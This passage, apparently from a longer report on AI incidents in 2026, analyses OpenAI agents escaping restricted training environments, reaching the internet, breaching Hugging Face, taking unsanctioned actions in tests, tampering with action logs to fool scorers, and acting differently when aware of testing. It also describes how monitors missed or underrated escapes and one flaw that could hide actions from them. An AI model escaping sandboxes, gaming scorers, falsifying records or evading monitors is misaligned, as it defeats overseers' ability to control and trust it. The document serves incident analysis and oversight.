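OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring of models' written reasoning during the riskier kinds of training and testing. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but a monitor should do well on a failure its designers have already studied, and OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

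An incident on 20 September was a better test. An agent in a training run, which was not supposed to have live internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within about 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. This was much faster than the 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach.

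But the run continued for another two and a half hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it failed to stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff responding to the most severe alerts should pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they could show it was a false alarm. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

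The agent's questions to the chatbot were harmless in themselves, and one of the answers was that Paris is the capital of France. But OpenAI was worried because, in arguing that the model was safe to run, it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had got out by similar routes, some of which the monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some cases, the monitors had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't got out at all.

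OpenAI also said that its training had already correctly penalised this behaviour. The model did it anyway, so a developer can't assume that correctly penalising a behaviour in training has stopped it.

### Pauses, investigations and what had changed by December

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. After the September incident, it paused training again for its most capable models, along with testing and tool use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after July had not been enough.

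The second pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company fixed these flaws and concluded that agents had no easy route to the internet that they could use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult or that the monitors would detect.

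The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This fits the tobacco precedent poorly, because a company with a strong commercial reason to sell a product delayed it before it had hurt any customers.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not put on the brakes, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it should not be counted as a quick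 official response to that incident.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits whose staff had studied the July attack, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. California's lawsuit followed in November, and Australia was planning a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. So five months after the intrusion, OpenAI had chosen to make the main changes and had itself decided to resume training.

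### What controlled tests add

Nobody knows how many agent runs took place without incident, so the cases above can't give a rate of misbehaviour. Tests can give one, because the testers choose the number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of a cybersecurity test. If the runs were independent and alike, the underlying rate was probably between 5% and 14%.

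The figure applies to that test, not to ordinary use. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network, which encourages aggressive behaviour. They also had internet access without clear instructions on how they could use it, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to the unsanctioned actions, according to OpenAI's account of the evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of the unsanctioned actions, though people who deploy agents will often write vague prompts too.

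Even a low rate of unsanctioned actions matters when developers run many agents. The July test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion involved tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 8%, a company that starts 10,000 runs should expect an unsanctioned action in about 800 of them. AISI's test is also too small to measure rare behaviour well. Even if AISI had seen no unsanctioned actions in its 122 runs, the true rate could easily have been as high as 2.4%, or 240 runs in 10,000.

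In another experiment, Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Following a single run showed this increase more clearly than comparing two different models would have. But one run can't establish how often this happens, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it.

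If a model does behave differently when it notices a test, its test results become gradually more misleading as it notices more tests. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave 10% of the time when it doesn't notice the test and never when it does. If it noticed 2% of tests, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. At 20.6% they would measure 7.9%, still close enough to be useful. At 95% they would measure 0.5%, and might well conclude that the model was nearly safe.

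The Hugging Face agents are a counterexample, because they knew they were being scored and behaved worse as a result. They had worked out the correct answers to most of their questions within hours, but kept going for days because they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. A system that knows it is being tested seems to behave well only if it thinks the test rewards good behaviour.

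### Do the incidents support the hopeful view?

Christiano and others expect AI to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, and expect people to learn from the small failures. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. Nobody is known to have died, and the agents seem to have been trying to pass tests, not to gain lasting power. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face intrusion 36 days after disclosing its role. The company's first response to the intrusion came faster than the grounding of the 737 MAX after that aircraft's first crash.

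Some remedies also seem to work. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own result, on a test it designed after the event, but it suggests that the July agents were dangerous partly because OpenAI had removed protections that its customers normally have. Some agents also refused to take part in the attack, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

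I think this is good evidence that AI developers can detect and respond to failures much faster than the makers of older products did. It is weaker evidence that they will respond well enough. OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour in May and knew it was linked to a test in June, but the test continued. The September incident happened less than a month after the company published its lessons from July. Both fit Carlsmith's point that noticing a problem is not the same as solving it.

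Outsiders have also had trouble checking what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The signs missed in May and June fell mostly outside that period, so the public must rely on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the tests continue. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained of reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

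METR wants independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. It has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Air crash investigators already work in roughly this way. In the United States and Britain they are independent of the aviation regulator, and an airline can't limit how far back they look.

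Companies' own danger thresholds are not much of a substitute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes an expert who thought that, on a plain reading, the July agents had met OpenAI's definition of a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether they had. The definition was vague enough to argue either way.

These incidents were numerous and visible enough to give Weil's proposal for near misses plenty of cases in 2026. The proposal would have worked less well for the Medicare breach, where the victim was unaware until OpenAI wrote to it.

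### More capable systems might fail differently

The 2026 agents discussed their plans in written reasoning that OpenAI could read, and many noted that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but in every case the researchers saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

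Even so, some of the tampering worked. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two may be describing different records, but anyone reconstructing an incident would want to know which records the agents could change. A more capable system that wanted to hide from people could start with methods these agents developed for another purpose.

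The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed. Some came to light because agents crashed a service or attacked a company that was watching for intruders. Others emerged only because OpenAI reviewed its old records, which cost more than $500,000 a day. The number of known cases therefore depends on how hard people look as well as how often agents misbehave. An agent careful enough to avoid both the alarms and the later review would not be counted.

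One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". That seems too pessimistic if it means there will be no more visible failures, since more came to light within weeks. But if companies report fewer incidents in 2027, that could mean only that their agents have become better at escaping notice, as Carlsmith warned.

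Developers can get some evidence on this by testing their monitors on misbehaviour they already know about. OpenAI did this after an earlier incident in which it paused internal use of a model that had misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. It replayed situations in which the model had gone wrong, and the new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones that were still missed to be minor. This kind of check can only show whether a monitor would catch failures that have already happened.
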